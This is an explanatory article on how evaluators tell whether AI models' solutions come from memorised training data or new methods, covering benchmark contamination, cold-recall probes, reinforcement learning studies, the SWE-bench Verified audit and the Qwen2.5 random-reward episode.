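# How evaluators tell memorised solution patterns from new methods in the strategies AI models produce

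## Retrieved, recombined and new methods

When a language model correctly solves a hard problem in mathematics, programming or science, it may have reproduced an answer from its training data, applied a standard method, combined methods it already had, or arrived at a method that nobody supplied. The written solution is often consistent with all four possibilities, so evaluators have developed tests to distinguish them.

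The distinction matters for forecasts of capability and risk. If a model can use only methods that people have written down, the human record roughly limits what it can do, including the harm it can do. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, link the distinction to the safety and future course of these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which rests on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics and science problems that need "novel insight" among the tasks that most experts thought AI could not perform. That list predates models such as GPT-6 and records opinion at the end of 2025 rather than a current limit.

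### How a model comes by its methods

Developers begin by pretraining the model on billions or trillions of examples. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. A text model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Nobody marks which passages contain methods, so the model trains the same way on a page that works through a sum as on a page that gives only the total. The result is called a base model.

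Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from checking the answer automatically.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such procedure. For each question, the training program sampled 16 answers, checked them, and gave each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then shifts the model towards the correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same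 correctness reward, so that reward doesn't shift the model towards any of them. RL of this kind works on what the model already produces at least occasionally, but each update changes the model, so it may later produce methods it couldn't at the start.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers left out supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might restrict what RL could find. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout of the response, so the rise in accuracy does not show whether the model's methods were new.

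To test what a model can do beyond its training examples, evaluators hold out some problems, keeping them out of the training data. A developer might train a model on sums below 100, 200 and 500 and hold out the sum below 1,000. The model cannot have memorised the held-out sum in that round of training, but it could have memorised it during pretraining if the same exercise was in the corpus. Evaluators call such exposure "contamination".

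### Four histories of one answer

A model can find the sum of the odd numbers below 1,000, which is 250,000, in at least four ways. These correspond to four grades of novelty.

| Grade | What the model does | With the odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | Reproduces an answer from training | Prints 250,000 because the exercise and its answer were in the data |
| Familiar method | Applies a procedure from training with little change | Pairs 1 with 999, 3 with 997 and so on: 250 pairs of 1,000 |
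| Recombination | Joins methods it already has in an arrangement it was not trained on | Takes the formula for the sum of all whole numbers up to 999 (499,500) and subtracts the even ones (249,500) |
| New method | Arrives at a procedure that is neither in the reference set nor a routine combination of procedures in it | Tries small cases (1, 4, 9, 16), finds squares, shows that adding 2n + 1 to n² gives (n + 1)², and squares 500 |

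The reference set in the last row is whatever the evaluator measures novelty against. "Memorised pattern" covers the first two rows, since a model can memorise a procedure as well as a number.

All four histories can produce the same text. A model that has memorised the number can print the pairing argument underneath it, because textbooks contain that argument too, and a model that did find the squares may print only 250,000. For similar reasons, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a final answer is not enough to identify the process behind it. They want evaluators to score the intermediate steps for validity and for faithfulness, which is roughly whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. This would help expose a recalled answer with a derivation added afterwards. It would help less in distinguishing the other histories, because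 even a perfectly faithful record of the pairing method doesn't show whether the model learned pairing or devised it.

Their own scale runs from memorisation (near-exact reproduction) through comprehension (learned associations that survive rewording) to reasoning (a multi-step search whose length depends on the problem). It classifies how a model computes an answer, so a long search that uses only textbook tools counts as reasoning even though it contains no new method.

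The boundaries between the grades are vague. If the training data showed pairing only for consecutive numbers, pairing odd numbers is a small change, and most people would still call the method familiar. The evaluator has to decide how much change counts as "little" and which combinations count as "routine", preferably before seeing the results.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Many of these distinctions are older than language models. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, published *The Creative Mind* in 1990 and condensed it in *Precis of The Creative Mind* (1994). Her article *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) sets out three ways new ideas arise.

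Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within the mostly unstated rules of an accepted style of thinking and finds possibilities the thinker had not reached before. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up the chemistry of aromatic compounds.

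Boden calls transformation the most surprising kind of creativity, but she also holds that most of the historically new work of professional artists and scientists is exploratory, so the list should not be read as a simple ranking. She admits that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded. Someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

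Boden separates the kind of creativity from the question of who had the idea before. An idea is P-creative (psychologically new) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. It is H-creative (historically new) if it is P-creative and nobody in history has had it before. A schoolchild who works out the rule of squares for odd numbers unaided is P-creative but not H-creative, because the rule has been known for about two thousand years. A model that reproduces a method from an unpublished manuscript in its training data is not H-creative either, even if the method is absent from the published record, because the idea was not new to the model.

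*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns the typology into mathematics tests with matched training and test problems. In the exploratory test, a model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure. In the compositional test, it trains separately on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

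For the transformative test, the training problems require counting the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can do by listing cases. The test problem requires counting the words of length n one can form from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases becomes impractical as n grows. A shorter method is to count all 3ⁿ possible strings and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

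Sun and colleagues use Boden's terms somewhat differently. They use "exploratory" to mean applying the same method to a larger instance, which is much more modest than the exploration Boden credits to Mozart. Counting everything before subtracting the exceptions is a change of approach relative to the training problems the experimenters chose, but it is a standard technique and not a discovery in mathematics.

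### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a general reason why a high score cannot show whether a model has memorised a solution or found a new method. When a person plays chess well, we can soundly infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine's skill may not come from such an ability, because its developers can write the knowledge in by hand or supply more and more training data. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill.

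Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with suitable actions and matches any new situation to the nearest stored one. The table's capacity to generalise is small and fixed, but with enough stored situations it can master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. He concludes that evaluators can infer ability from skill only after they account for prior knowledge, experience, and how much the test differs from both.

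Nwadike and colleagues argue that how a model solves a problem can depend on how many similar problems it has seen. After seeing 3 school mathematics problems of a certain type, a model may need real multi-step work to solve the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by completing a pattern. The problem and the score can be the same in both cases.

Chollet discusses the complaint that this moves the goalposts, so that every machine success stops counting as soon as people understand it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described this as an "AI effect". Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product, because the researchers who built the chess program showed intelligence and the program is what their intelligence produced. His reply seems right on this point. He also judged that deep-learning systems generalise only locally, but he was writing about the systems of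 2019, and the argument about measurement does not depend on that judgement.

It is hard to check what a language model has already seen, because its experience is a vast training corpus, and Pleiss and colleagues point out that these corpora are largely opaque to outsiders. For chess, they use a public database of master games as a stand-in and treat a position as familiar if it occurs there at least 1,000 times. Most fields have no comparable record.

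### New relative to what

A method can only be called novel relative to a stated reference set. Evaluators mainly use three: the training data, the behaviour of the starting model (the model before the training stage under study), and published human work.

Whether the rule of squares counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Suppose developers remove every text about sums of series from the corpus, and the trained model reaches the rule anyway. The rule is then new relative to the training data but old relative to the human record. Now suppose they leave the texts in, and the starting model adds the terms one by one in each of a thousand attempts, but after RL it squares 500 every time. The rule is then new relative to the starting model's observed behaviour but old relative to both the training data and the human record. In this second case, the claim that "RL taught the model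 a new method" would be true of the model's observed behaviour, but badly misleading if readers took it to mean that the method was absent from the training data or the human record.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys several real cases of machine discovery. BACON, a program from the 1980s, searched numerical data for constant ratios, products and differences, and rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws that were new to the program. The information scientist Don Swanson combined separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to propose a connection that no publication had made. His work shows that a recombination of published findings can be new to the human record. King also credits Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics, with the first scientific discoveries that a machine made through its own cycle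 of hypothesis and experiment, but he helped build Adam, so his assessment is not independent.

Chollet calls generalisation "system-centric" when the situation is new to the system, and "developer-aware" when it is new to both the system and its developers. BACON's builders chose its search rules and already knew the laws it went on to find, so its rediscoveries count for less by the developer-aware standard.

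### Cold-start probes

To learn what a model brought to a problem, evaluators measure it before it gets the data, examples, feedback or training whose effect is in question. "Cold-start probe" is an umbrella term for these measurements, though not a settled one in the field. These probes take two forms.

A cold-recall probe asks for the solution while withholding what a solver would need to derive it. An evaluator might ask for the answer to "the textbook exercise on summing odd numbers" without giving the upper limit. A model that replies 250,000 cannot have calculated it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, use such a probe for scientific formulas because a remembered formula may be indistinguishable from one that the model inferred from data. They give the model a specification of the input and output variables but no measurements,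 and count the formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts match its structure.

A cold-start baseline gives the starting model the whole problem, usually many times, and counts how often it succeeds. If the starting model already squares 500 in 3 of 1,000 attempts, later training has made an existing method more common rather than introduced it. The usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, but evaluators interested in methods also have to read the correct attempts to see how the model solved the problem. The recall probe checks the method against the training data, while the baseline checks it against the starting model's behaviour. Neither test shows whether humans had already recorded the method.

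The literature on training usually uses "cold start" in another sense, for fine-tuning a model on worked examples before RL. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on thousands of such examples and called them "cold-start data". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two purposes for this warm-up, teaching the output format and keeping RL stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term in the same sense but puts the number of examples above 100,000. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), however, applies the term to R1-Zero, which had no supervised warm-up.

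Inconsistent terms can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong baseline. Worked examples in a warm-up can teach a model a method, so an evaluator who wants to know what RL added should test the model after the warm-up and before RL. Using the original base model as the baseline would credit RL with whatever the model had already learned from the examples.

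## How solutions reach a model before the test

A model can learn a method from a warm-up before RL. Test items and their solutions also reach models through pretraining data, RL tasks, text written by other models, and web pages read during the test. These routes undermine different claims of novelty because some give the model the answer, some give it the method, and some give it only practice on similar problems.

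### Copies and rewordings of test items

The simplest way for a solution to reach a model is as an exact copy in its training text. Developers crawl the web for this text, and many benchmarks (fixed sets of problems used to compare models) are on public websites with their solutions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This measures exposure on the web, but a given model may not have been trained on those pages. They also estimated that contamination added about four points to scores, but they calculated this with a fixed multiplier instead of measuring it.

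Outside evaluators can find direct evidence that a test item was in a model's training data only if they can search that data. The developers of Olmo 3 publish theirs. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data. In the RL data, they found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. When the training data contains a copy of a puzzle, an evaluator can't rule out that the model recalled the answer, though it may have worked the puzzle out.

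Paraphrases and translations supply the same solution in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. To find such texts, they converted every training text and test item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A language model then judged whether the training texts with the closest vectors to each test item posed the same task. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the competition problems from CodeForces. The language model missed some duplicates that people had marked, so the true CodeForces figure is probably higher.

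One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers write this function so often that any large corpus of code would contain it. A duplicate like this is more a sign that the benchmark consists of familiar methods than a leak, and even thorough filtering would not make the benchmark a test of new ones.

### Many problems of one type

Training data can make the method for solving a test item familiar to a model even if the data contains no version of that item. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems of one kind instead of 3. They distinguish "task contamination", in which a benchmark's training examples appear in the pretraining data, from contamination with the test items or near copies of them. In task contamination, the answer is new to the model but the method is familiar, so the model has not found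 a new method by solving the item.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how far the effects of such practice generalise. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half, and then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the simplest rewording for MuSR (reasoning over short stories) and ZebraLogic.

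| Benchmark | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose just as much on the half of the benchmark for which the model had seen no duplicates. Fine-tuning on texts that were only close in topic barely changed accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when gains reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is thin, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the MuSR control both times, and the control may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, the gain carried over to the control, which looks more like a general improvement at Python.

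They then tried a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained without duplicates, which fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The proportion may also be too high for most benchmarks, since MBPP consists of stock exercises and MuSR had no natural duplicates in the Olmo data. Still, an evaluator who wants to make a claim about methods should hold out the whole type of problem, because a model can still practise on similar problems if only the individual items are withheld.

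### RL environments and synthetic data

An RL environment, the program that sets tasks and checks attempts, may generate puzzles of the same type as the test without containing any test items or written solutions. If the model learns a method this way, a search of the training text will find no description of it, because the model produced the method during training. The method may be new relative to the starting model, and RL may even have found it, but the model didn't devise it when it met the test problem. An evaluator who looks only at the test could easily think it did. Spiesberger and colleagues did not cover the synthetic data that leading developers generate through RL environments, so their counts omit this route.

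Another model can also carry a benchmark into the training data. Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a practice called distillation. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a teacher's synthetic examples may closely mirror benchmark items, so that the student learns the benchmark without anyone intending it. If the student's developers use only web text from before the benchmark's publication, but the teacher trained on later text, the solutions can still reach the student. An evaluator therefore has to know when the teacher's training data ended, as well as the student's.

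A model that trains on a teacher model's worked solutions learns methods as well as answers. In the fine-tuning experiments on MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used to train Olmo 3, and a better teacher produced further gains on MuSR. Some of the improvement that seems to come from duplicates may therefore come from learning Claude's methods.

### Web search during the test

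A model with a search tool can find the solution after its training has ended. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) studied this with six medical benchmarks and several research agents, which search the web repeatedly before answering. They distinguish three levels of leakage: the search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, a page contains the question or its source passage, or a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

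Only pages that gave the answer reliably helped. Pages with the question but no answer had mixed effects. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its working prediction was correct 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% one step later. The 19% is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong when it had not yet made a prediction.

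Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates overall scores by up to 4%. The estimate compares questions with and without leakage, and assumes that the two groups were equally hard. They also tested Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. The agent visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of them, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

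### Selection on one test set

A test score can be misleading even when no test problem or solution reaches a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 50% of problems of this type in the long run, and tests them on the same 100 problems. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the developer releases that version, it will score about 50% on new problems.

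The same thing happens more slowly when a developer repeatedly adjusts prompts and training data and keeps whatever raises the score. Each choice adapts the system a little more to that test. If an evaluator then compares the selected model with a starting model that had only one try, the nine points can look like a new ability.

### How much retrieval adds to a score

Let r be the share of test items whose answers the model can retrieve and s the share of the remaining items that it solves. If retrieval always works, the score is

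S = r + (1 − r)s.

If a model can retrieve solutions to r = 30% of the items and solves s = 40% of the rest, its score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, or 58%. If the retrievable items are as hard as the rest, the model would have solved 40% of them anyway, so retrieval adds r(1 − s), or 18 points. The same leak adds only 3 points for a model that solves 90% of the other items. If retrieval succeeds only with probability c, the first term of the score becomes rc.

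With r = 0.60 and s = 0.97, the formula gives Gemini an expected score of 98.8%, almost exactly the 99% that Wang and colleagues observed. The difference between 97% and 99% is only two questions in a hundred, though, so it could also be chance. Even severe leakage can barely inflate a strong model's score.

For claims about novelty, the share of correct answers that came from retrieval matters more than the inflation in the score. In the 58% example, that share is 0.30/0.58, or about 52%, so an evaluator who picks a correct answer to study as a possible new method will pick a retrieved one more than half the time. In the Gemini case, the score hardly moved, but for 60 of the 100 questions a correct answer is no longer evidence that the agent worked anything out.

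Evaluators need to know r to calculate s from S, and they rarely do. A score of 58% could come from no retrieval and a true rate of 58%, or from 50% retrieval and a true rate of 16%. Removing the suspect items doesn't fully solve this, because they may be easier than the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates.

### Contaminated skills and contaminated combinations

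In a composed task, which a model can solve only by joining two or more skills, contamination matters if the model has already seen the skills joined, but not if it has only seen them separately. For example, Sun and colleagues built a test that combines common factors of whole numbers with roots of polynomials. If a model learned to find roots from thousands of textbook pages, the test is no weaker, because it assumes that skill and measures whether the model can join it to the other one. Evaluators often teach the separate skills on purpose.

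Worked examples of the combination in the training corpus would invalidate the test. Suppose a model has both skills but cannot combine them, so s = 0. If the corpus contains solutions to 30% of the composed items, the model scores 30% by recalling them, and that entire score is false evidence of recombination. The polynomial test is vulnerable to this problem because algebra textbooks cover the greatest common divisor of polynomials.

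Contamination of the separate skills misleads evaluators if they use scores on those skills to predict the score on the composed task. Suppose a model performs one skill correctly 40% of the time and the other 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and it combines the skills perfectly, it should solve 36% of the composed tasks. If retrieved answers have inflated the first score to 58%, evaluators will predict 52%, and when the model scores 36% it will appear to have trouble combining the skills even though it combines them perfectly.

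### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its change has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that investigated why models had improved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

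OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, and checked for functions missing from the description in 18.8%. A solution passes one of the tasks only if it contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description.

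These figures apply to a subset chosen for difficulty, but 59.4% of its 138 tasks is about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that hasn't memorised the original repairs would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. A model that has memorised them can score higher because it can supply the names the tests require, so the flawed tasks unintentionally test memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned that a parameter absent from the task description had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

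To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks' descriptions, solutions and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised. Another model graded the responses and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away, and researchers read the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original solutions or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and solution from its identifier alone.

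This is good evidence that each of the three had seen some of the solutions. It doesn't establish r, because OpenAI published examples but no rate, and a model that can recite a repair after 15 turns of coaxing may not recall it during an ordinary test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so the benchmark was unsound despite having less contamination. Scores on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

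### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

In 2025 several groups reported that RL could improve mathematical reasoning with almost no supervision. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on standard benchmarks even when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. If models could learn mathematics from random rewards, researchers would have had to rethink what RL does.

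In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the benchmarks. As a behavioural test for memorisation, they gave the model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none and answered 2% correctly.

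Wu and colleagues also found a fault in the baseline. Researchers had tested the base model with a chat template, the formatting that marks a question as part of a dialogue. The model had never trained with that template and did much worse with it. A large part of the apparent gain from RL only restored the performance the model already had without the template.

For a clean comparison, researchers generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations and 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each for validation. Because exact answers often had many decimals, they gave partial credit for answers that were close. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and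 brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

They also propose a mechanism for the effect of random rewards. The RL algorithm limits how far an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of one), here to 20% of its previous value in either direction. Random rewards average out within those limits, but beyond them the updates push the probability back. A token at 50% can be pushed down from above 60% or up from below 40%. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102% (0.85 × 1.2), which it can never exceed, so only the upward push ever acts on it. Training therefore makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model has memorised an answer, the tokens of that answer are already likely, and random rewards help the model produce it.

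The contamination seems well established. The inference from RandomCalculation is less secure, because long sums differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, and the partial-credit reward was different too. Wu and colleagues also suggest that correct rewards led the model to new reasoning paths, because its responses shared less wording with its earlier ones. On ten-step sums, the overlap was 0.19 with correct rewards and 0.25 with random ones. This is weak evidence that the model found a new method, since it could have reworded the same one.

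A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the memorisation account. It tracked the probabilities the model assigned to various texts during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more probable while the problems and answers taken together became less probable, as one would expect if the model were learning to retrieve answers at the expense of its general language ability. Llama showed no such split. Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5.

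Yan and colleagues saw small gains on LiveMathBench, which they treat as uncontaminated. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they attribute these gains mainly to better formatting. Their work on the model's internal layers is harder to interpret, because they labelled a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. A question the model had really learned to solve would get the same label.

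This episode, which involved models from 2024 and 2025, shows that a contaminated benchmark can make a useless training signal look effective. Testing a second family of models is an easy way to detect the problem. Correct rewards still helped on fresh problems, so the episode isn't evidence that RL teaches nothing.

### What preventive measures catch and miss

Developers try to keep test items out of training data by removing training texts that overlap with a benchmark (deduplication). GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters. These methods catch verbatim copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven published or standard methods to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5%, and all seven together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Comparing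 meanings instead of strings would catch more, but 15 to 40% of even the closest pairs were not duplicates, so a developer who filters on similarity alone will discard useful text. None of these methods is designed to remove other problems of the same type as the test items.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can then discard any document that contains it from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. Filtering works only if developers do it, and it catches only copies that keep the string. People who retype a problem on a forum leave the string out, as do models that paraphrase a problem. Exam questions that circulated on revision sites before they became part of a benchmark never had it. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering for canary strings and also password-protecting the files.

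Private test sets keep the items away from web crawlers and search tools. Lan and colleagues, for instance, changed the numbers in benchmark problems and never released the altered versions. A model can still train on similar problems, and an item adapted from a public source isn't original just because it is private. Developers who receive a score after every attempt can also use those scores to choose between versions of a model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and whether they stay secret then depends on what the developer keeps.

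A model is very unlikely to have memorised the answer to a generated problem, such as one from RandomCalculation, if the range of possible problems is large enough. But generating new problems does not make the method for solving them new. Every RandomCalculation problem can be solved with the ordinary rules of arithmetic, and a developer with access to a public generator can train a model on as many of its problems as they like.

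Wang and colleagues recommend limiting agents that search the web to a closed collection of sources, which they call a sandbox, and recording every page each agent visits. Which sources are suitable depends on the test. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, showed no leakage on the 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

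## Asking for the solution while withholding what is needed to derive it

When evaluators can't search the training data, they can use a cold-recall probe to look for memorised solutions in the model's behaviour. Some probes withhold the measurements, and others withhold the end of the question or the room to reason.

The evaluator samples several answers, because a model's output varies between attempts, and compares each with the known solution. The evaluator then uses a rule chosen in advance to class the item as recalled or not recalled. The model next takes the full test, and the evaluator reports the results separately for each class. If the model succeeds only on recalled items, memory is the likely explanation. Success on the other items is better evidence that the model worked something out, though it may still have memorised a solution that didn't appear in the sampled answers.

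### Scientific laws recalled without data

Huang and colleagues used such a probe in SciLaws-Bench, their set of 118 problems from six disciplines. Each problem comes with scientific data and published formulas that predict one quantity from others. For the probe, they gave a model every variable's name, symbol, unit and description, and the typical ranges of the inputs, but no measurements or text from the papers. The model had to write the standard formula as a short Python program, choosing the most commonly cited version if there were several.

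Fourteen models each wrote five programs per problem, and GPT-4.1 compared every program with the best-performing published formula. The coefficients could differ, but the variables, exponents, number of terms and type of function had to match, so a straight line didn't match a power law. Three matches out of five counted as recall. Five researchers also labelled 135 of these comparisons, and GPT-4.1's labels matched their consensus on 89%. After correction for chance, its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another.

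All fourteen models recalled 11 of the formulas (9.3%), including the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption. No model recalled 46 of them (39.0%), and some but not all models recalled the other 61. Individual models recalled between 15.3% (GPT-4o-mini) and 44.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the formulas, and GPT-6 recalled 33.9%.

The models then took two discovery tests, with up to 30 turns per problem. In the first, they received real data and had to find a formula that would predict held-out data well. For the second, Huang and colleagues changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term, and built a simulator that followed the altered version. The models started this test with no data and had to choose which inputs to try in the simulator. The table gives averages over the fourteen models.

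| Outcome | Formulas all models recalled | Formulas no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: clearly better fit than the best published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real data: about the same fit | 49% | 16% |
| Simulator: recovered at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Simulator: recovered the complete altered formula | 12–13% | 12–13% |

On real data, models seem to submit a known formula when they can recall one. GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for gravity at different latitudes and matched its performance. On a problem about the efficiency of chillers, whose published formula no model recalled, it fitted a new form that did much better than the published one. But familiarity is not the only difference between the two groups of problems. A law that every model can recall has usually survived long testing and is hard to beat, while an obscure formula may be weak.

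The simulator avoids this problem because nobody had published its altered formulas. Recall helped models find the published form but made no difference to whether they found the complete formula. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the rest. GPT-6 recovered the complete formula in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model had recalled, so memory of the published formula explains little of its success.

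This is good evidence that GPT-6 can infer a law it has not seen, but not that it has a new method for doing so. The agents fitted candidate formulas to data and compared them, as scientists and older programs do.

### Other ways to test recall

Evaluators also use four tests that need no variable specification. None of them requires the training data.

| Test | Change to the input | Access needed |
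|---|---|---|
| Truncated question | Removes the end of the question | The model's outputs |
| Masked option | Hides one answer option | The model's outputs |
| Zero-CoT truncation | Prevents step-by-step working | The model's outputs; token probabilities make it more sensitive |
| CoDeC | Adds another item from the same dataset | Token probabilities |

Asking Qwen2.5 to complete truncated questions exposed its memory of MATH-500. This test must show the model enough of a question to identify it, but not so much that the rest is easy to guess. In a pilot for *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), 20% of a riddle was often too little to identify it, while 60% left mostly a stock closing question that a model could guess. The test also depends heavily on wording. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of problems from MATH, which it had trained on, and kept the best of 16 completions. Word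 overlap with the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for the original problems but 0.27 for paraphrases, and the share of problems with a correct answer fell from 39% to 19%. The test could therefore miss contamination in a model that had trained only on paraphrases.

In masked-option guessing, the evaluator hides a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, tells the model which answer is right, and asks for the missing text. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six models with their 513 MMLU questions. In a companion test, they blanked out the longest content word in each question. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact hidden word. They flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions per model and concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of them.

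The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it compared the models with random guessing, estimated at about 5% for half an option and 0.002% for a word. A fluent reader who has never seen the exam would do much better. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", anyone can supply the fourth, and readers can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options word for word.

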